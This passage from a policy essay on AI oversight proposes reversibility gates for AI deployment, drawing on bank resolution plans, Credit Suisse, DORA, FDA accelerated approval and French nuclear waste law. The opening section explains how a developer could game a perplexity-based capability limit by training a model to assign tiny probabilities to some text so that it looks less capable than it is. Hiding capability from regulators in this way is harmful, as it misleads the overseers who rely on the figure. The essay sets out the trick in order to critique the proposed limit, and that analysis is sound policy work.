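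Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the measure an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit, one of which was gaming. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan argued a laboratory could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the figure worse without making the model less capable.

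Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

A subtler trick would also work. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Suppose a model's loss is 0.70. If its developer trains it to give one piece in every hundred a probability of one in a million, −ln *p* is 13.8 for each of those pieces and the loss rises to about 0.83. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a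 loss of about 0.76. This model would therefore appear well short of that point when it had already passed it.

Kaplan's other two objections apply even if companies report every figure honestly. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, so it misses what the model gains from later training by reward. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects a limit on the first stage to push companies towards more training by reward, which may be more dangerous.

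Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objection does not depend on trusting Kaplan. Larsen and colleagues, who support the proposal, agree that companies could game the measure. They would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain models to bring out abilities a company had hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into pieces. They favour the limit anyway because they expect people would notice crude gaming and could then improve the standard.

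Reversibility metrics have an advantage over perplexity because outsiders can check them without a laboratory's training code. For example, an inspector can count how many referrals a hospital handles without its model. Outsiders cannot repeat perplexity measurements, because each laboratory makes them with its own private code.

### Unannounced drills with real users

The regulator should choose the date and department for a reversal drill at random and tell nobody in advance, so that the drill reflects ordinary conditions. The drill should cover both routine and difficult work, and last long enough for the first day's confusion to pass.

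Even a small programme of drills can reveal a missing fallback. Suppose three of the hospital group's ten departments have no relief clerks, and a regulator picks one department at random each quarter. Each drill has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the gap, so the chance of finding it at least once in four drills is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The group saves €600,000 a year by not employing the 15 clerks in its plan, so a fine would have to exceed about €790,000 to make cheating unprofitable over the year.

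Drills harm users, however. After two years the group handles 800 fewer referrals a day without the model than with it. A two-week drill in one of ten equal departments would delay about 1,100 referrals, and some patients could get worse while they wait. The same drill in a department of the same relative size at Hospital C, which has a weak model, would delay only about 350. Drills do the most harm where people gain the most from the model or have lost the most skill, and they are also most needed where skill loss is greatest.

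Exempting urgent referrals would reduce the harm, but the drill would then not test the cases in which a failed fallback matters most. Clerks could partly test these cases by processing past urgent referrals by hand, with the patients' names removed, without delaying anyone's care. Managers should also be able to stop a drill that is going badly, but a stopped drill would have to count as a failure. Otherwise, managers could avoid any bad result by stopping early.

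People can also cheat in a drill by secretly using AI, as some participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. Clerks with a long queue and a phone in their pocket would be at least as tempted. An inspector who wants to know what staff can do without any AI therefore has to watch them work as well as check the totals.

### Independent measurement

An outside inspector has to choose the sample, record the results and keep the baseline. A developer that could pick among five inspectors would tend to pick the most lenient, and would benefit much as companies do when they publish their best score. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the inspectors and paying them from a fee shared by all developers.

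Inspectors also need access to information that organisations have good reasons to protect. To check the hospital group's figures, they would have to see patient records, staff rosters and the records of which software calls the model. At the Pentagon they would need security clearance. According to Faisal, Kaplan suggests stationing outside auditors inside AI laboratories because some important systems are used only there. That would help with internal deployments, where no customer could report a problem, but auditors who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to fail them.

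The regulator should set the timetable as well. Buhai models an AI company that controls how often it publishes evidence about performance and safety, and the model predicts that the company will go quiet just before a major release. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on real companies, and in the model the quiet periods are public, so nobody is deceived. But if the prediction is right, a regulator that relied on companies' own publications would have the least evidence just before the largest changes.

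### Money deposited in advance

A developer could also deposit money before release and lose it if reversal fails. The deposit gives the developer a reason to keep the deployment reversible, and it pays for restoration if the developer has gone out of business.

A deposit alone can give a supplier surprisingly little incentive to keep a deployment reversible. Suppose a supplier deposits €450,000, the cost of restoring the hospital group's capacity, and could cut the chance of a failed reversal from 60 per cent to 10 per cent by helping to keep staff in practice. If the chance of an actual withdrawal is one in ten, this saves 0.1 × 0.5 × €450,000, or €22,500 on average, so the supplier would spend no more than that on helping. If it would also lose the deposit for failing a drill, and a drill was certain to take place, the saving would be €225,000, ten times as much.

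The United States has used a similar remedy in mining for decades. Companies that mine metals on federal land must guarantee the cost of cleanup, usually with a bond or deposit held by the Bureau of Land Management. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 48 operations whose owners had stopped work without cleaning up. The guarantees were too small at 25 of them. For the 43 operations with cost estimates, cleanup was expected to cost about $136 million. Guarantees covered $69 million and other sources nearly $11 million, leaving about $56 million unfunded. Some operators had provided too little or nothing, and some of the companies backing the guarantees had gone bankrupt.

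Mines that were still open looked much safer. In 2008 the same auditors reported that the Bureau held about $982 million for clean-up at 1,463 operations, and that only 52 of these, fewer than 4 per cent, had too little money set aside. The Bureau put the total shortfall at $28 million, but the auditors put it at $61 million because the Bureau had subtracted surpluses at some mines from shortages at others, and one mine's surplus cannot pay for another's clean-up.

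The two reports are not strictly comparable, since the government tightened the rules in 2001 and some of the 48 failures happened before then. But companies short of money are probably more likely both to abandon a mine and to have provided too little cover. The share of open mines with enough cover may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when an owner abandons one.

Guarantees still paid for about half of the clean-up. AI deposits might do worse at first, because almost nobody has estimated the cost of rebuilding a skill, while engineers have long experience of estimating the cost of filling a pit. The hospital group's restoration cost was zero at launch, so a deposit based on that figure would also have been zero. The deposit would have to start from a forecast and grow with use. Large deposits would also favour rich developers over small ones, though a small developer could pay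 an insurer to provide the guarantee, as many mining companies do.

### When the developer refuses

A developer may prefer losing its deposit to withdrawing its system. If it earns €100,000 a month from the hospital group, it recovers the €450,000 deposit within five months of refusing to withdraw. A penalty that grows each day would remove this advantage if a court would enforce it and the developer could pay.

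Customers may side with the developer, since they would lose the model's benefits if the deployment failed the test. If both gain from a false score, neither has much reason to report it. A regulator would need other sources, such as clerks who can, without risking their jobs, report that a fallback exists only on paper.

Withholding the next approval may work better than a fine. When American regulators asked Volkswagen to explain the road tests, it offered technical excuses and a recall that did little to reduce the pollution. The company admitted what it had done only after the regulators said they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The admission came well over a year after the first published results, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would feel this pressure sooner, but one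 that has stopped releasing models or has already published its weights would hardly feel it.

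## What similar rules in other industries have achieved

Regulators in finance, medicine and nuclear waste already have rules that make permission depend on a way back. Four of them resemble a reversibility gate:

- Large banks must have a plan for their own failure.
- Financial firms in the European Union must be able to leave their critical technology suppliers.
- American drug companies may sell some medicines on early evidence, and the regulator can withdraw them if later trials fail.
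- France will allow a deep nuclear waste site only if later generations can change the decision.

The bank rule provides the most evidence, because American regulators have punished a bank under it and Swiss officials once came within hours of carrying out such a plan.

### What American banks had to show

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued large banks because letting them collapse would have done more damage. Resolution is meant to be the alternative. Authorities restructure or wind down a failing bank while its payments and deposits keep working, and shareholders and lenders bear the losses instead of taxpayers.

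The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to write plans for their own failure, often called living wills. According to JD Supra, the rule covered bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. A plan has to show how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly without destabilising the financial system. The bank identifies the subsidiaries that do essential work, estimates how much cash each would need during a failure, and explains how they would keep shared services such as IT if the group broke up. A release gate for AI would require much the same information about dependent systems and fallbacks.

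The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review the plans. If they jointly find a plan not credible and the bank does not fix it, they can demand more capital or restrict the bank's growth. If the bank still has not fixed the plan after two more years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

At first the rule produced mostly paperwork. In August 2014 the FDIC judged the plans of 11 large banks not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so the banks faced no penalty. The two agencies first acted together in April 2016. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) lists five banks whose plans failed: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (Grosshandler,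 Krimminger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agencies could not agree on Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Each agency rejected one of the two plans without the other's support, so neither bank faced the formal deadline.

The five banks had until 1 October 2016 to fix their plans. Four succeeded, but Wells Fargo had still not dealt with problems in its legal structure and shared services. In December the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies. Four months later, the agencies accepted a revised plan and lifted the ban.

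This penalty stopped the bank from expanding without affecting its existing customers. Similarly, if an AI system failed a renewal, a ban on wider deployment would stop its expansion without affecting its existing users.

The eight large banks simplified their legal structures, placed more cash where a failing subsidiary could reach it, and signed contracts that commit the parent company to support its subsidiaries. None of them has failed since, so nobody knows how well these changes would work. In 2024 the agencies tested whether banks could unwind their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) under conditions the banks had not assumed. The agencies found weaknesses at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, even though the banks had been planning for more than a decade.

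Outsiders find it hard to judge how strict the reviews are. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* reports that the Government Accountability Office urged the agencies to publish their review framework, because secrecy could undermine confidence in the plans. The agencies did make all eight banks publish part of their October 2016 submissions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies post public sections of "targeted submissions" for eight firms* (2016).

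The rule also had a gap in coverage. Silicon Valley Bank grew so fast that it had only recently come under planning requirements when it failed in March 2023. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. Officials had little planning information to work with. An AI product can gain users faster than a bank gains deposits, so if a gate applies only above a certain size, the review would need to start well before the product reaches that size.

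### Credit Suisse's plans in practice

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, writes the resolution plan for a large bank, using information the bank provides. The bank writes a separate recovery plan, which explains how it would save itself before the state steps in.

Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that Credit Suisse had earned full marks for resolution planning only months before its rescue. The marks come from FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023), which covers 2022 and leaves out later events.

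Some of that preparation was real. In November 2022, when Credit Suisse was already in trouble, FINMA held an exercise with live data to see whether the bank could produce the accounts that a restructuring would need. About 70 people from the foreign and Swiss authorities took part. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), the bank's data were good.

The recovery plan did much worse. FINMA had approved it in 2022, while asking for improvements. When Credit Suisse tried to carry it out, the bank could not get the sale prices it had assumed or find buyers for some businesses in time. Managers refused to sell others because those businesses were central to the bank's strategy. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) adds that between October and December 2022 the bank decided three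 times against drawing emergency loans from the central bank, partly because it feared how this would look.

A written fallback plan can fail in the same way at an organisation that buys an AI system. The hospital group's managers might list "return to manual work" as an option and then refuse to use it because of the queues it would cause. A regulator could ask in advance who would decide to return to manual work and what they would lose by doing so.

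One of the bank's main safety figures, its parent company's capital ratio, was also misleading. In 2017 FINMA let Credit Suisse's parent company offset the effect of an accounting change in calculating its capital. FINMA expected this "regulatory filter" to add about 8 billion Swiss francs, but it added 15.3 billion when first used. Without the filter, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 per cent at the end of 2019 to 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The committee concluded that the filter had hidden the parent's true condition and let the bank avoid raising capital when that might have been easier.

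### The weekend of 19 March 2023

Credit Suisse customers withdrew about 130 billion francs between October and late December 2022. The run resumed in mid-March 2023, after several American banks failed and the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more.

By Sunday 19 March, FINMA had a restructuring order ready to sign. Under it, shareholders would have lost their entire investment, and holders of the bank's riskiest bonds would have lost another 16 billion francs. FINMA would have converted 57 billion francs of other bonds into new shares. The Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for handling bank failures, reports that the bank would have reopened on Monday with very high capital, equal to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

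FINMA never signed the order. The authorities instead arranged for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and the central bank offered credit of up to 250 billion. UBS gave up the guarantee in August, and the government earned about 200 million francs from its guarantees.

People still disagree about whether the plan would have worked. The Financial Stability Board, which was assessing an international framework it had designed, calls the plan an "executable alternative" and concludes that the events showed the framework to be sound. Foreign authorities told the Board that they had been ready to support the plan.

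*The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), an independent report that the Swiss finance ministry requested from the Expert Group on Banking Stability, is more cautious and leaves open whether the plan could have worked. Most of the people the group interviewed thought the risks were surmountable. The finance ministry and the central bank put more weight on the danger that converting so many bonds in a nervous market would set off a global crisis. There was also legal risk because American investors held many of the bonds. Converting them would have required either registration with the American securities regulator, which can't be completed in a weekend, or an exemption that the regulator does not confirm in advance.

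FINMA's defence of the merger resembles an argument from option value. If the merger had failed, the 57 billion francs of bonds would still have been available to absorb losses, whereas a failed restructuring would have left only bankruptcy. That was a good reason to try the merger first that weekend. But the merger removed a future option, because Switzerland now has only one bank of this kind and cannot arrange the same rescue for UBS. It also required more public support. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, reporting remarks by Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, notes that the restructuring plan would have placed losses on more of the bank's lenders.

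Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether officials could have carried out the legal steps with whether customers would have left their money in a restructured Credit Suisse on Monday morning. The November exercise and the foreign assurances are good evidence that officials could have carried out the steps. They provide very little evidence about what customers would have done, and it is hard to see what rehearsal could have settled that.

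### Why a good plan was not enough

FINMA had planned mainly for a bank that had lost capital, but Credit Suisse was running out of cash. FINMA's planned restructuring would have raised the bank's capital by 73 billion francs without bringing in any cash to pay departing customers. Keeping a second AI model as a fallback has a similar limitation, because it covers the loss of a supplier but not a fault that both models share.

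The cash had to come from the state, and Switzerland had no ordinary law for providing it. The Financial Stability Board had recommended such a law in 2016, and FINMA and the Swiss central bank wanted one by 2018. The government settled the outline only in spring 2022 and then had to use emergency powers on 16 March 2023. Both the plan and the merger depended on state cash, so Credit Suisse had received full marks for a procedure that nobody could have completed under the ordinary law of the time.

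FINMA also had only a few days between realising that the bank might fail and the failure itself, rather than the two to four weeks it had assumed. It could still act in time because its preparation since the autumn had cut the time it needed from 7–10 days to about five.

The parliamentary committee also faulted officials for discussing the results of the November exercise in a committee of senior officials but not in the steering committee, where the finance minister met the heads of the central bank and FINMA. So the group that would have to choose between the plan and its alternatives did not discuss the best evidence about the plan. In an AI reversal drill, the executives who could order a withdrawal should take part, or at least have to respond to the results.

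The plan still had some value. FINMA believes that the prospect of a restructuring gave Credit Suisse a strong incentive to accept the merger. After repeated demands, FINMA had also forced the bank to prepare documents for a possible buyer, which it says let UBS complete its checks within five days. FINMA is judging its own work, but the reasoning is plausible. Similarly, a customer that can manage without its AI supplier is in a stronger position to demand a repair, even if it never leaves.

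Swiss Parliament (2024), announcing the committee's findings, credits the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis and does not blame them for causing the bank's collapse. That verdict concerns the authorities' conduct, not the plan, which remains untested. No country has yet put a bank of this importance through a full resolution.

### Exit plans for technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It comes closest to a rule about AI, because a bank that uses a model on a supplier's servers for a critical task needs an exit strategy for that service, just as it would for cloud storage.

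The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving customers a worse service. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. Firms also keep a register for their supervisors of how hard each critical supplier would be to replace, whether an exit plan exists, and whether the firm could bring the service back in-house. These entries are crude, self-reported metrics of reversibility.

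DORA requires exit plans to be "sufficiently tested", which can be interpreted in many ways. The European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines used the same words and gave the example of analysing the cost, staff and time a transfer would take. A bank could do this analysis in a spreadsheet without transferring anything.

Supervisors have found banks falling short even on easier duties. In February 2024, before DORA applied, the European Central Bank reported that more than a tenth of large banks' outsourcing contracts for critical functions broke the relevant rules. Banks had not audited most of those contracts in the previous three years. These figures cover outsourcing in general and do not show how many exit plans banks have tested on a live service, but a bank that has not audited a supplier for three years is unlikely to have rehearsed leaving it.

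Exit plans that each look sound can also fail together. If ten hospitals name the same backup supplier and it has room for only two, eight of the plans would fail if all ten hospitals had to switch at once. DORA partly addresses this by letting European authorities oversee the suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on. They named 19 in November 2025, including the largest cloud companies.

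DORA deals mainly with switching, so it would have helped with the kind of cost the Pentagon faced when it replaced Claude. It does much less to reduce lock-in loss, because a bank could have an excellent plan for switching models while its staff forgot how to assess a loan without one.

### Medicines approved on early evidence

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a rule that is very close to release on condition of reversibility. It can approve medicines for serious conditions before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better, if the company shows an effect, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

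Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, is the best-known test of the arrangement. The FDA approved it in February 2011, mainly because it reduced births before 37 weeks in a trial of 463 women. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in March 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost as common with the drug (11.0 per cent) as with a placebo (11.5 per cent), and the babies were no healthier.

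FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company objected and asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023. In terms of the timing condition for AI systems, detection took eight years and the decision another four. The withdrawal took effect at once, so Makena would have received a perfect score under a gate that measured only the time to withdraw.

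Approval had also slowed the effort to find out whether the drug worked. Once doctors could prescribe the drug, American women had little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Fewer than a quarter of the participants came from the United States, and the company later argued that the results might not apply to American patients. METR had a similar problem studying software developers who would not work without AI.

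Other drugs besides Makena have had late confirmatory trials. In September 2022 the inspector general of the American health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of those were past their original completion date, one by nearly 12 years. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials. Some delays were harmless or unavoidable, and many of the drugs may work, but a company that expects a bad result benefits from delaying it because it can keep selling the drug in the meantime.

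In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must now report on progress every six months, and failing to pursue a trial diligently is an offence. Congress also shortened the procedure for withdrawing approval, which the FDA first completed with the cancer drug Pepaxto. That withdrawal took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with 30 for Makena. Pepaxto was an easy case, however, because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

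The first of these changes would be the most useful for AI. A developer could be required to set up its comparison group and start measuring skills before a wide release, while many people still do not use the model. AI is a harder case than drugs because an organisation that gives up a model may have lost the ability to manage without it, whereas a patient who stops taking an ineffective drug usually has not.

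### Reversible disposal of nuclear waste

France plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste about 500 metres down in clay at Cigéo, a site in the east of the country. A 2006 law requires the disposal to be reversible for at least 100 years, and a 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of later generations either to continue building and running the site or to reconsider earlier choices. The operator, Andra, must begin with a pilot phase and be able to take waste back out. The government must review the project with the public at least every five years, and only parliament can authorise final closure.

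The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, separates two ideas that the French law combines. Reversibility is the ability to go back on decisions, and retrievability is the ability to get the waste out. Its scale for retrievability has six stages:

1. The waste is in a store, before disposal.
2. It is in an underground cell that is still open.
3. The operator has sealed the cell.
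4. The operator has sealed the whole zone around the cell.
5. The operator has closed the entire site.
6. In the distant future, the containers have decayed.

At each stage, retrieval becomes harder and more expensive, but safety also depends less on people and more on the rock and the seals. The main objection to easy retrieval rests on this shift. An open tunnel needs ventilation, pumps, guards and money for as long as it stays open. If war or neglect interrupts that work, water may get in or somebody may steal the material. Keeping the site open for later generations could therefore leave them with a more dangerous one. French safety guidance reflects this concern and does not allow reversibility measures to compromise safety.

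Nobody has tested the rule at Cigéo, since Andra applied for a construction licence only in January 2023 and no waste has gone in. StocaMine, a French store for toxic chemical waste in an old potash mine in Alsace, is a discouraging precedent. The authorities licensed it in 1997 on the understanding that the storage would be reversible. A fire ended deliveries in 2002. While officials and local people argued over what to do with the waste, the rock slowly closed in on the tunnels and made removal more dangerous. The operator eventually took out some of the waste, mainly material containing mercury, and the government decided to seal in the remaining 42,000 tonnes or so. Cigéo has stricter rules and different rock, but StocaMine shows that storage meant to be reversible can stop being so while people debate whether to remove the waste.

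The safety objection also applies to some AI fallbacks. An old version that a developer keeps for rollback may have a security hole that the new version fixed. Practice without the model can also do harm if the model makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Suppose the hospital group's clerks misdirect 3 per cent of referrals by hand and the model only 1 per cent. If each of the 50 clerks works one day in ten by hand, together they process 100 referrals a day by hand and make two extra mistakes a day, or about 700 a year. The practice may still be worthwhile, but a regulator should count the patients affected by those mistakes when setting the requirement.

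Engineers have good reasons to think that nuclear waste is safest in its irreversible final state, but nobody can yet claim the same about a society that has permanently given up doing some kind of work without AI. The French approach of deciding in stages carries over to AI better than the scale itself, because each stage needs a fresh decision and parliament makes the last one.

### Who gains from delay

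Wells Fargo repaired its plan within four months of its penalty, while Makena stayed on the market for four years after its trial failed. Banks and drug companies differ in many ways, and repairing a plan is easier than giving up a product, but the two companies also had opposite incentives. Wells Fargo could not expand until it had satisfied the regulators, so it had reason to act quickly, while Makena's maker could keep earning money from the drug until the regulator had finished.

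A gate for AI could copy the first arrangement. If a developer missed a drill or sent its results late, its permission to add customers would lapse automatically, and the regulator would not have to prove that anything was wrong. DORA has no such automatic consequence for an untested exit plan, so many firms will probably do the minimum.

The choice of test matters almost as much. Banks' derivatives plans looked adequate under the banks' own assumptions but weaker under the regulators' assumptions. Credit Suisse passed an exercise that tested its accounts, then failed because of a run on its cash. In each case, the regulator learned most when it set conditions the bank had not prepared for.

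Neither remedy would have decided what happened to Credit Suisse. FINMA had a plan, legal authority and foreign support, but the Swiss authorities still preferred another solution, and they may have been right. A rule can make people prepare a way to reverse course and keep it in working order, but someone still has to choose to use it, usually in a hurry and when a less painful alternative is available.
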